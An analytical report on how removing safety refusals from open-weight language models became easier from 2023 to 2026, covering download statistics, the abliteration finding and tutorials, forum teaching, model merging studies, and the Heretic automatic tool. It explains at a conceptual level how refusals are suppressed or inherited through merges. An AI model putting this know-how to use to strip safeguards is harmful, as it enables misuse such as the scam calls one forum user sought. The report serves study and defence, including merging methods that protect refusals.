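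The 10.1% of downloads attributed to quantized repositories is probably much too low. Sokhansanj inferred precision from labels and names, not from the files, and counted repositories without a quantization label as unquantized. Mradermacher, which specializes in compressed copies, had 21.5% of all tracked downloads. Both figures can be right only if many of its downloads were counted as unquantized. This may have happened because its repository names in Sokhansanj's test sample include "GGUF" but not the number of bits.

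Download counts have other weaknesses as a measure of use, several of which Sokhansanj acknowledges:

- Hugging Face counts downloads per repository. A repository may contain several versions of a model, and the total does not show which one people took.
- The public figures do not identify users. A developer who loads a model on a fresh rented machine every day adds a download each time, while someone who keeps one file on a laptop adds a single download and may use it for years. This probably inflates the figures for full-precision models, which developers are more likely to use.
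- Counts were missing for 837 of the 8,608 repositories.

Evidence from running machines suggests the opposite. SentinelLABS, a security company's research arm, worked with the scanning firm Censys on *Silent Brothers*, which examined 175,108 Ollama installations open to the internet. Four-bit formats made up 72% of the quantization levels it observed, and 16-bit formats 19%. This is consistent with people mostly running compressed models, but the sample covers all kinds of models, not just uncensored ones. It also leaves out people who use Python libraries, and Ollama supplies mostly compressed files by default. The scan therefore can't establish what users of uncensored models prefer, but it makes the 10.1% figure less plausible.

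The largest gap in Hugging Face's statistics is downloads through other registries. When a user gets Dolphin from Ollama's library, for example, Hugging Face does not count the download. Sokhansanj judges other sources, such as Civitai, ModelScope and GitHub, to be far less widely used, but does not discuss Ollama's library. Yet of the applications using uncensored models that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 43% mentioned Ollama in their documentation and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. These figures reflect the choices of developers, some of whom may use Ollama to run files from Hugging Face. Even so, counting only Hugging Face downloads may miss many downloads of the models that are easiest to run.

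Uncensored models are harder to find on hosted services. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models running on other companies' computers. People who wanted a different uncensored model generally had to download it or rely on someone who had.

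## 2023 to 2024: Forums, tutorials and video guides

By 2024, someone could run an uncensored model without knowing how it was made. But people who wanted to alter a model, or whose download failed to start, still had to learn from someone who knew more. Much of this teaching took place in online tutorials, comment threads, chat groups and videos. How far it lowered the skill needed depends on whether a guide can teach everything a person needs to know to remove safeguards successfully.

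### What written instructions leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a similar question in the early 1970s, after a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and physicists elsewhere wanted one. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories tried to build it. The laser was neither large nor very expensive, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked there.

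In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the articles lacked. Builders working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Instructions can also make a job look harder than it is. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A second laboratory could not machine them that precisely. Two others built working lasers without that precision. One filed the shapes roughly by hand, and the other, an American laboratory, used lengths of banister rail.

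*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact, but that nobody has put, and perhaps nobody can put, into words, formulas or diagrams. Explicit knowledge can be recorded in a document.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, applied the idea to the atomic bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argue that if the designers died without training successors, the world would in a sense have uninvented the weapon. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, cites the Soviet Union, which had a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The Soviets still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the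 Americans had needed for the original. They spent some of that time producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

### How much of safeguard removal is tacit

Some of the engineer's seven tasks depend partly on tacit knowledge. People learn from practice what a healthy training run looks like and which warnings they can ignore. Hartford needed help from friends to work out why one run was so slow.

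An article about a laser leaves the reader to build it, but a notebook contains the code itself. A copy therefore runs the same steps as the original, including any its author never thought to mention. Collins lists four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine, the last of which is a "turnkey" package that replaces the tacit knowledge. A runnable notebook comes close to that, as long as the reader's model and computer resemble the author's.

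Software also gives quicker feedback. In the sapphire case, a Glasgow team was trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a crystal. The team spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending the crystal before learning from the Russians that this particular piece was worse than they had thought. Someone who has altered a language model can ask it a question it used to refuse and read the answer within seconds, though damage to its other abilities is harder to notice.

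Confidence that a task can be done also matters. One physicist told Collins that starting a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. Anyone trying to remove refusals in 2024 could download finished models and see that it was possible.

Removing safeguards therefore seems to have required mostly explicit knowledge. People needed tacit knowledge to work out why an attempt had failed and to judge whether the result was any good.

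### From a research finding to a runnable notebook

On April 27, 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, reported that a chat model's refusals depend on one simple internal feature. Abliteration edits the model's weights so that it can no longer use that feature. The finding came from interpretability research, which studies how models compute their answers, and the researchers published a demonstration notebook with it.

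A developer known as FailSpy then wrote a notebook based on theirs. Maxime Labonne, who also publishes a free course on language models, made FailSpy's version simpler and easier to understand for the tutorial *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024). The tutorial's address on Labonne's site contains the date June 4, 38 days after the research post. The Hugging Face version, with a hosted notebook, followed on June 13, 47 days after the post. The researchers' full paper came out five days later, on June 18.

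The tutorial did not remove all seven of the engineer's tasks to the same degree.

| Task | What the tutorial provided | What it left to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | A method, with an explanation | Finding another if it failed |
| Preparing data | Ready-made examples | Nothing |
| Setting up software | A hosted notebook | Access to a large enough graphics chip |
| Editing the weights | Complete code | Starting each step |
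| Diagnosing failures | A few hints | Any problem that Labonne had not foreseen |
| Testing | A quick check of some sample answers | Judging those answers and measuring lost ability |
| Packaging | Code for converting and uploading the model | Compression, which redistributors might do |

Testing required the most judgement. The code tried several candidate edits, and the reader had to compare the sample answers and choose an edit. Labonne suggested a few things to change if none was satisfactory.

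The tutorial includes several small details of the kind people used to learn by visiting a laboratory, and a novice might have spent days discovering any one of them. The software could not load Labonne's chosen model directly, so Labonne passed on a workaround from FailSpy's notebook. The code also includes a way of saving memory, credited in a comment to another developer, and a comment warning that too many examples can use up all the memory.

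The edited model scored lower than the original on every benchmark Labonne tried. Like MacKenzie and Spinardi's crude bomb, it worked, but a specialist could make a better one. Further training recovered most of the loss, except on a set of mathematics problems, and took 6 hours and 45 minutes on six professional graphics cards. Readers who could barely run the notebook were unlikely to attempt this training, but they could download Labonne's repaired model, which also came in compressed versions. The page therefore served people at level 3, who run a prepared notebook, and at level 4, who use a finished model.

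Many later makers of abliterated models seem to have relied on a few people's code. Lin and colleagues identified 548 such models, 180 of which had descriptions that named the script used. Those descriptions named only six different scripts, and at least three of the six came from FailSpy or Labonne. The makers of the other 368 models may have written their own code or used someone else's without credit.

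This history seems to conflict with 10a Labs' statement that removing safeguards required working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025. From June 2024, a reader could run Labonne's steps without understanding the mathematics. Yet production of uncensored models rose sharply after an automatic tool appeared in November 2025, which suggests that many people had still faced a real obstacle with the notebooks.

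### What threads, chat groups, model descriptions and videos add

Beginners can ask questions in a forum thread, but not in a notebook. Collins describes mismatched salience, in which the expert doesn't realise what the beginner needs to hear and the beginner doesn't know what to ask. In a laboratory, they solve this by watching each other work. In a troubleshooting thread, a beginner posts an error message, and somebody who has seen it before recognises the cause. The exchange stays online, so others with the same error can find the answer by searching. This works less well when a model runs but gives strange answers, because there is no error message to search for. In some threads, people could skip learning altogether, for instance by asking mradermacher for a compressed copy of a model instead of finding out how to make one.

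Chat servers such as those on Discord are closer to personal contact. Members answer one another within minutes, and newcomers learn which models and tools the regulars trust. Lin and colleagues identified two models that a commercial role-play service had renamed by reading its users' conversations on Discord. Both were versions of Hartford's Dolphin. Old messages on these servers are hard to find, however, so members tend to answer the same questions repeatedly.

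Lin and colleagues found 1,620 uncensored models made by training or fine-tuning. Of the descriptions published with these models, 562 stated the type of training and 637 listed the data, so most omitted at least one of the two. A member of the Canadian laser laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. An incomplete model description matters less than an incomplete article, because the finished model is published with it.

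Videos can convey what Collins calls ostensive knowledge, which people can show but not adequately describe. A screen recording shows where to click, how long an installation normally takes and what the program looks like when it is working. This probably helps most with running a finished model or a fine-tuning notebook, where a beginner's main difficulty is often an unfamiliar interface. But the presenter can't see the viewer's screen, so viewers have to notice for themselves where their screen differs from the one in the video. A video is also harder to correct than a web page when the software changes.

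### Underground forums

Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models on Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums, three forums where earlier research had found advertisements for malicious AI services. They searched with 1,124 keywords taken from the names of uncensored models and collected 16,106 listings. After filtering out listings unrelated to language models and checking the rest by hand, they had 32 left, which together mentioned 61 uncensored models.

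Twenty of the 32 were advertisements for applications, some of which were advertised as running on GPT-J, a model that never had safeguards. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative to the chatbots that criminals sell to one another. They recommended 60 models, and one user shared a script and a list of suitable models.

The teaching that Lin and colleagues describe covered how to build an application around a model that someone else had already uncensored, which takes level 4 skills and some level 3 skills. Forum members had little reason to teach one another how to remove safeguards when they could download uncensored models for free.

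The count of 32 is a minimum, because a search for model names misses any post that explains a method without naming a model, and Lin and colleagues could not access private conversations. The proportion, 32 out of 16,106, also does not measure how much forum members talk about the subject, because Lin and colleagues used keywords to select what they collected.

It is also unclear who learned from these posts. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which uses a large archive of cybercrime forum posts, distinguishes between AI tools that lower the barrier for newcomers and tools that make experienced users more productive. The 12 instructional listings could have done either, because a person who needs a script to run a model may be new to crime or an experienced fraudster who is new to AI.

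In a more recent exchange, a user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another user recommended an automatic removal tool, with hardly any instruction. The security company Alice found the exchange, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR's Huo Jingnan.

### How many readers succeeded

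Popularity figures don't measure how many people learned from a guide. A Hugging Face page listed Labonne's tutorial with 386 upvotes. Some of the people who upvoted it may have used it to uncensor a model, while others may have just liked the explanation or meant to come back to it. Video views are even less informative, since they include people who gave up halfway through. Failed attempts are also hard to count, because most people who get stuck probably don't report it.

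Published models provide better evidence. According to 10a Labs, roughly 640 accounts on Hugging Face had published an uncensored model by the time the automatic tool appeared in November 2025. That figure leaves out people who kept their models private, and some of the accounts belonged to engineers who needed no guide.

Between 69% and 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods published only one model. They may have found the work too hard to repeat, or they may have wanted only one. Producers who used the software library behind Labonne's notebook averaged 3.5 models each, compared with 2.1 for those who fine-tuned on data with the refusals removed. Abliteration may have been easier to repeat once someone had it working, although the people who chose it may also have been more committed.

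The people who published abliterated models had mostly succeeded in suppressing refusals. When Lin and colleagues tested a sample, the models answered 68.0% of harmful prompts without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 12.5% for the originals. But people whose attempts failed had nothing to publish, so a sample of published models can't show how common failure was. Researchers could measure this by giving a guide to people with no background in machine learning and recording how many produced a working model and where the others got stuck.

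### The case for teaching openly

Labonne acknowledges that refusals help prevent misuse, but presents abliteration as a general way to customise a model. FailSpy, for example, used it to give a model a melancholic conversational style. A student who works through the notebook learns how to examine and edit a model's internals, which are skills that people designing better safeguards also need.

The original paper argued that publishing the finding added no new risk, because people could already remove safeguards cheaply by fine-tuning. The researchers hoped it would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage sturdier safety training. Their argument about risk is a good defence of publishing the finding but a weaker defence of publishing runnable code, because a notebook also helps people who could not have done the fine-tuning.

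Others defend access to the models themselves. In the report carried by WYSU, Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, says that uncensored models can help catch criminals and aid cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, says that police could use one to simulate a possible attack. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automatic tool, objects to a very small number of companies deciding what is acceptable. Many users simply complain that models refuse harmless questions. Most of these people need a finished model more than instructions for making one, so their needs do not justify every tutorial.

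The strongest reason for teaching openly is that other researchers need to be able to check the work. For about twenty years, nobody outside Moscow could repeat the Russian sapphire measurements, and some Western scientists began to doubt them. Collins attributes part of the delay to know-how that had not left the laboratory. Similarly, people developing a defence against abliteration need to run abliteration to test it. They could get the code privately, as scientists sometimes do with sensitive material. Beginners would then have to wait, probably not long, for somebody to rewrite it from the published description.

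## 2024 to 2025: Merging toolkits and the spread of removed safeguards between model families

Labonne's notebook and Hartford's training scripts uncensored one model at a time, while merging combines models that other people have already altered. Someone who likes an uncensored model but finds it weak at reasoning can merge it with one that reasons well, without training anything. People who merge models for other reasons can also weaken refusals without meaning to.

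### The arithmetic of a merge

The usual methods combine models that descend from the same starting model, which researchers call the base. In the previous sections a base model was one with pre-training only, but here it can also be a chat model that has already learned to refuse. Each parent is a fine-tuned copy of the base, so subtracting the base's weights from the parent's leaves exactly what fine-tuning changed. A merge adds a share of each parent's change to the base:

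merged weights = base + λ₁ × (parent 1 − base) + λ₂ × (parent 2 − base)

The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change goes into the merged model. In a simplified example, a chat model has only two weights. The first controls how readily it refuses, and the second controls how well it does mathematics. One parent has lost most of its refusals, the other has had extra training in mathematics, and both multipliers are one half.

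| Model | Refusal weight | Mathematics weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Parent without refusals | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics parent | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Merged model | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The first parent's change is (−0.8, 0) and the second's is (0, +1.0). Adding half of each to the base gives (0.6, 2.5). The merged model refuses less than the base and is better at mathematics, but it has only half of each change.

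Toolkits offer many variations on this formula. Some discard the smallest changes, or keep only one direction when two parent models change the same weight in opposite directions. Others drop changes at random and enlarge the rest to compensate. The result is still close to a weighted sum. For one published merge, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, could therefore estimate the proportions to within 0.011 from a small sample of its weights.

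### Why behaviour does not follow the arithmetic

Averaging the weights of parent models does not necessarily average their behaviour. Refusal depends on many weights acting together, and each layer works on the output of the one before, so half of a change to the weights can have nearly the full effect on refusal or almost none.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested this with two versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They trained one to sort medical requests into four levels of harm, which it did with 77.0% accuracy, and the other to refuse jailbreak attempts, which it did 88.0% of the time. Each scored 0.8% on the other's task. If abilities diluted as they do in the toy example, an equal merge would refuse about 44% of the attempts and sort about 39% of the requests correctly. Instead, the four merging methods they tried kept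 almost all of the refusal ability, with refusal rates of 81.1% to 85.3%, but little or none of the sorting ability, with accuracies of 0.6% to 12.9%.

The two sets of changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they were not cancelling each other out. The refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far in each layer, and Choudhary and colleagues think this difference decided the outcome. When they retrained the refusal model on a much smaller dataset, matched to the other model's, one merging method reversed its result, keeping more of the sorting and losing most of the refusals. The other three still lost the sorting, so the size of the changes may not be the whole explanation. The experiment also covered only one pair of very small models. Still, a person who merges an uncensored model with an ordinary one can't predict from the proportions how often the result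 will refuse.

### What MergeKit took off the user's hands

The standard software for merging is MergeKit, an open-source toolkit from the American company Arcee, described in *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024). The user writes a short configuration file that names the parent models and a merging method, with no programming. The software loads only the parts of each model needed for the current step, so it can run on a laptop with limited memory and no graphics card. Arcee also put a graphical version on Hugging Face, where the user uploads a configuration or picks a ready-made example, presses a button, and receives the merged model in their own account.

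Merging eliminates data preparation and training from the engineer's seven tasks. The toolkit handles most of the software set-up, and its graphical version also uploads the merged model. The user still has to choose compatible parent models and check how well the result works. This is level 3 work (running a prepared tool), and many merges are easier than running a fine-tuning notebook. Configuration files are also easy to share, so a beginner can copy someone else's and swap one parent for another.

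MergeKit does not remove refusals itself, so someone must already have removed them from one of the parent models. Goddard and colleagues say the standard methods require the parents to have identical architectures and the same starting weights. Ordinary merging can therefore transfer an uncensored Llama model's lack of refusals to other descendants of the same Llama model, but not to Qwen. Techniques for joining different architectures need further training, and techniques for models with the same architecture but different starting weights had not come into wide use by 2024.

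Training data can move between families more easily. Lin and colleagues identified 398 datasets with harmful content, of which language models had generated at least 55. The descriptions of 11 of them credited uncensored models, including a version of Dolphin. Anyone can use such a dataset to fine-tune a model from any family, but this requires training, which merging avoids.

### Why people merge models

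Most reasons for merging have nothing to do with safeguards. Goddard and colleagues' demonstration combined Meditron, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2. Despite extensive further training on medical texts, Meditron beat the chat model on only one of three medical tests and did worse on general knowledge. On the test it won, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, Meditron scored 38.4 and the chat model 35.9, while three of the four merges scored between 38.7 and 39.2. The best merges also beat both parents on a test of general knowledge, another result one would not expect from simple dilution. This partly explains the appeal of merging, since a hobbyist with some disk space and a little patience could sometimes get a model better than either parent.

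Bin Adil and Aamir describe merging as a large, active subculture with its own tools and a presence on public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. *Arcee's MergeKit* reports that thousands of models had been made with the toolkit by 2024. Hobbyists combined the best merged models with one another, then merged the results. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) found that after enough generations the models barely differ, so further merging achieves little. The paper compares this to inbreeding.

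Some people do merge models to get an uncensored model with extra abilities. According to 10a Labs, they typically blend an uncensored model with others to improve skills such as reasoning. Lin and colleagues found 744 uncensored models made by merging, 538 of them with MergeKit and another 42 with a simplified version of it. One, intended for role-play and storytelling, combined six models in three stages, and two of the six were uncensored. Its maker presumably wanted a model that would not refuse to write dark plots, and for purposes like this, refusals are one of several properties that hobbyists adjust.

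### How a missing safeguard loses its label

Suppose someone merges an uncensored model with a reasoning model and names the result only for its reasoning. A second person, who wants a model that can write novels with coherent plots, merges that result with a model trained on fiction. A third compresses the new model to run on laptops. Because the first person left "uncensored" out of the name, the second and third may never have known that it applied. The compressed model still carries part of the change that removed the safeguards, because each merge passed some of it on.

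How much the effect of removing a safeguard persists through further merges depends on the other parent models. If the merged model in the toy example, with a refusal weight of 0.6, is merged equally with a model that still has the full 1.0, the result is 0.8. Another such merge brings it to 0.9. In this simplified picture, the effect fades over the generations as long as each new parent refuses normally. But in a subculture where people keep merging the same favourite models, both parents may descend from the uncensored model, and then merging them does not dilute the effect.

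Hugging Face's records are a poor guide to a model's ancestry. Publishers may name a model's parents in its description, but they don't have to, and nobody checks what they write. Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier research which found that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parentage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million Hugging Face models, found families with many generations of derivatives and a significant resemblance between members of the same family.

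Lin and colleagues tested a merged model that has nothing in its name about refusals, though one of its parents has "Evil" in its name. Someone who searched Hugging Face for uncensored models by name would not have found it, which is one reason why they also traced models through their ancestry. The merged model answered 58.2% of the harmful prompts without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 85.5% for the "Evil" parent and 47.3% for the other. That is below the parents' midpoint of 66.4%, but the answers it did give were almost as harmful as the "Evil" parent's. GPT-4 rated them 4.65 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 4.69 for the "Evil" parent and 3.83 for the other.

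### Experiments with aligned and unaligned parents

*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled test so far. The researchers merged three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters separately with a mathematics model and a publicly available uncensored model, using four methods at five strengths, which produced 120 merged models. They gave each one 400 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if two separate classifiers both labelled it harmful. This rule matched the researchers' own judgement on 84 of 100 sampled responses.

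| Chat model | Harmful responses before merging | After merging with an uncensored parent | After merging with a mathematics parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | Up to 61% | Down to 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | Up to 54% | Down to 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | Between 51% and 65% | Between 51% and 65% |

For Qwen and Llama, the rate rose steadily as the share of the uncensored parent increased. It depended on which parent was used and hardly at all on the merging method, with the four methods agreeing to within 3.5 percentage points. These merges add a single parent's change to the chat model, so at full strength the result is nearly the same as the parent, and the highest figures are unsurprising. The steady rise at lower strengths is more informative because it means that even a modest share of an uncensored parent removes some of a model's refusals.

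Ma and colleagues traced most of the apparent improvement from the mathematics parent to the way the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. The Mistral result is more worrying for hobbyists with innocent aims. Mistral's refusals were already weak, and merging in a mathematics model weakened them about as much as merging in an uncensored one did.

Merging models that all still refuse harmful requests does not necessarily weaken their safeguards. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five specialised versions of Llama 2 in every possible pair, at two sizes. On average, 0.0% of a standard set of harmful requests succeeded at both sizes. Llama 2's chat models also refused almost everything in the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, so this result fits the pattern Ma and colleagues found, in which a harmless merge may weaken a model's safeguards if its refusals were already weak,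 but not if they were firm.

A merged model can refuse plain requests and still be easy to jailbreak. Ma and colleagues tested 50 of the harmful requests with an automatic attack that searches for a string of text to get past a refusal. The attack raised the rate of harmful responses from between 10% and 24% to between 28% and 38% for mathematics merges of Qwen, while equivalent merges of Llama stayed at or below 12%. The gap was wider with a set of well-known jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 66% to 76% of the time on the Qwen merges and 22% to 24% on the Llama merges. The Qwen merges inherited this weakness from the developer's original model, which was just as fragile. Its rate of harmful responses doubled from 24% to 48% under the automatic attack.

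In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues found that one misaligned parent can compromise the safety of a merged model. Ma and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues both cite that paper, but the newer results suggest that its subtitle, *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, is too absolute. For the models in this test, a bad parent did harm in proportion to its share of the merge, and Choudhary and colleagues' merges kept most of their refusals even though one parent refused almost nothing.

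Lin and colleagues compared 12 merged models from Hugging Face with their parent models. The merged models answered 65.8% of harmful prompts without a stock refusal phrase, against an average of 62.5% for the parents. All 12 came from a list of models already classified as uncensored, so these figures can't show how often merging with an uncensored parent removes refusals.

### Blending a chat model with its own base

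Merging can weaken a model's safeguards even if none of the parent models has been uncensored. To make chat models' confidence better match their accuracy, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged Gemma and Qwen chat models with their own pre-trained versions, which had never learned to refuse. As the pre-trained share grew, scores on a test of toxic output worsened, then levelled off near those of the pre-trained model. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

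The paper argues that this adds no new risk because the pre-trained model is already public. That model sets a "safety floor", so any blend with a chat model must be at least as safe. The argument holds for knowledge, since a blend should not contain dangerous knowledge that both original models lacked. It is weaker for usefulness. A pre-trained model is a poor assistant, as GPT-J's users found, but a blend might follow instructions nearly as well as the chat model while refusing almost as rarely as the pre-trained one. Someone with bad intentions might prefer that blend to either original model. The toxicity test does not rule this out, because it does not measure how well a model carries out a harmful request.

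### Merging methods that protect refusals

Merging can restore refusals as well as remove them, since fine-tuning a model to refuse changes its weights, as other fine-tuning does. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs* (Thakkar et al., 2024) tested this on versions of Llama 3 that had lost some of their safety when they were made experts in medicine or finance. Its method, MergeAlign, combines the weight changes that made the model an expert with those that made the ordinary chat model safe. The merged models were substantially safer than the experts, with little or no loss on tests of medicine and finance.

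SafeMERGE merges only selected layers with their safety-trained counterparts. Hammoud and colleagues generated safety examples and used them to tune each merge, but needing this data undercuts the main attraction of merging, which is that it normally requires none.

Ma and colleagues outline a method that needs no data. They compare a chat model with a public abliterated copy of it to identify which directions in the weights matter for refusal. Before merging, they remove the part of each parent's change that lies along those directions. In the toy example, the only such direction is the first weight, so the uncensored parent's change of (−0.8, 0) becomes (0, 0) and the mathematics parent's change of (0, +1.0) stays the same. To check that they had found the right directions in a real model, they deleted the most important one from Qwen. Harmful responses rose from 20% to 64%, while Qwen's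 scores in mathematics and general knowledge each fell by about one point.

The same comparison can flag a suspicious parent model before anyone merges it, whatever its name. But it recognises missing refusals when the parent was abliterated with much the same recipe as the copy used for comparison. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not repair damage in other directions, or a chat model that was fragile from the start.

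*The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* tested three common merging methods on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that some merges meant to improve alignment produced degenerate text, even when overall performance seemed to rise. The 2026 survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* recommends testing merged models with deliberate attacks as well as standard tests, because combining weights may create new vulnerabilities.

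Like the earlier defences for fine-tuning, these methods help only people who want to keep the refusals. They could help a hobbyist who chose an uncensored parent model by accident, but only if the hobbyist knew about the methods or a toolkit applied them by default.

### How much merging has contributed

10a Labs classified 547 of its 12,360 repositories as merges, or 4.4%, most of them based on Llama or Mistral models. That percentage understates how common merging is, because two-thirds of the repositories are compressed copies. Merges make up about 14% of the repositories that are neither compressed copies nor datasets. In Lin and colleagues' older collection, which ends in July 2025, merges are roughly a quarter of the models, excluding compressed copies. The share probably fell between the two studies because production by other methods rose sharply after November 2025, although the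 studies also define and find uncensored models differently.

Both counts are likely too low. 10a Labs searched mainly by keyword, which would miss merges no longer labeled as uncensored. The company also put each repository in a single category, so it counted a compressed copy of a merge as a copy and not as a merge. Ma and colleagues estimate that public hubs hold tens of thousands of merges of all kinds, but nobody has established how many of those descend from an uncensored model.

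A few merges are very effective at removing safeguards. The most compliant of the 20 modified models tested in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was a merge that complied with nearly all the prompts, against an average of 80.0%. One of its source models was also tested and refused more often. Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that merging can make a model less safe than its source models. That is possible, but an untested source model may have been just as compliant as the merge, and Sokhansanj also credits abliteration for the result.

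Merging did more to improve the choice of uncensored models than to provide the first uncensored version of a new model. A newly released model trained from scratch has no uncensored variants to merge with. Unless the developer also publishes the pre-trained version, hobbyists have to wait for somebody to remove the refusals by fine-tuning or abliteration.

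## November 2025 to 2026: Automatic removal tools and paid services

In November 2025, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that carries out abliteration automatically. After that, the first uncensored version of a new model appeared much sooner. Weidmann later said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A newcomer would be slower than Weidmann but no longer needs his expertise. Companies also run altered models on their own computers and sell access to them, so customers don't have to download one.

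### What Heretic made automatic

Labonne's 2024 notebook left users to choose between several candidate edits. Choosing well took some understanding of how a model computes a refusal, so beginners mostly had to guess. Heretic chooses automatically, and according to 10a Labs, the whole process now takes a single command.

Heretic takes over three of the engineer's seven tasks: choosing the method, handling the data and editing the model. The user still has to install the software on a computer with enough memory for the chosen model, and may get stuck if the program fails on an unfamiliar model. The user also has to check whether the altered model can still do the work they want. Using Heretic is still level 3 on the four-level scale, running a prepared tool, but it takes much less judgement than using a notebook did.

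The closest evidence to a trial with beginners comes from journalists. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, reports that the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The article doesn't give the model's size or the kind of computer used, and the Financial Times worked with the security company Alice on its tests, so this one success can't show how most beginners would fare.

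Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that removing safety features once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, went further, telling NPR in a report carried by WYSU that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI lab and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. That overstates both how hard removal used to be and how easy it is now, since hobbyists had been abliterating models since mid-2024 and a $400 laptop has enough memory only for small ones.

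### The rise in published models

10a Labs compared how many original uncensored models, not counting compressed copies, people published on Hugging Face before and after Heretic appeared.

| | January 2024 to October 2025 (22 months) | November 2025 to early March 2026 (about 4.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| New originals per month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Share of originals labelled as Heretic's | None | 55.5% in November, 54% in the first quarter of 2026 |
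| Accounts with at least one original, by the end of the period | About 640 | At least 1,055 |

People who used Heretic were also more likely to publish again. Only 48.7% of them stopped at one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods, and they averaged 4.6 models each. They had at most four and a half months to publish a second model, so the true gap may be wider. But early users of a new tool tend to be enthusiasts, and a few very active accounts raise the average. One of them, MuXodious, used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days.

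### Whether Heretic caused the rise

Heretic's models seem to have added to the usual output rather than replaced it, and the best evidence is the timing. In November 2025, Heretic's first month, 132 new originals carried its label. If that was 55.5% of the month's output, the total was about 238, and all other methods together produced about 106. Those methods had averaged 89 a month until then.

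Heretic's labelled models do not account for all of the increase over the whole period. If the tool's share stayed near 54%, it produced about 183 of the 338 models a month. The remaining 155 are well above the earlier average of 89. On these figures, labelled Heretic models make up about three-quarters of the rise.

Incomplete labels may account for much of it. Across the whole survey, 21% of originals did not indicate the technique used, and a further 17% had evidently undergone abliteration but did not name a tool. Some of these were probably made with Heretic, which would make its real share larger. But its share could also be overstated, because 10a Labs searched mainly by keyword. If Heretic's users tend to name the tool on their models' pages, the search will have found a larger proportion of their models than of those whose makers did not advertise the changes.

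The average of 89 a month may also hide a trend. If output had climbed steadily from zero to 178 a month by October 2025, the average would be the same, but the later rate of 338 would be less than double October's rate, rather than nearly four times the earlier average. Methods other than Heretic produced only about 106 models in November, which makes such a steep climb less likely. It doesn't rule one out, because some people who already made uncensored models may have switched to Heretic as soon as it came out.

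Another possible cause is the continuing release of open-weight models, which gives people more models to alter. The rise does not seem to come from a surge in Chinese models alone, because their share of new repositories has stayed between 43% and 51% since the third quarter of 2025, both before and after Heretic appeared. A larger supply of models from all countries could still have raised output. Growing demand could have too, since developers had started building more applications on uncensored models by mid-2025, months before Heretic existed. A count of the uncensored versions each new model gained in its first few weeks, before and after November 2025, would help, but 10a Labs did not publish one.

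However, new models and the tool are largely compatible explanations. A new release leads to an uncensored version only if somebody has the time and skill to make one, and Heretic reduced the need for both. Weidmann's 90 minutes with Gemma 4 is an extreme example.

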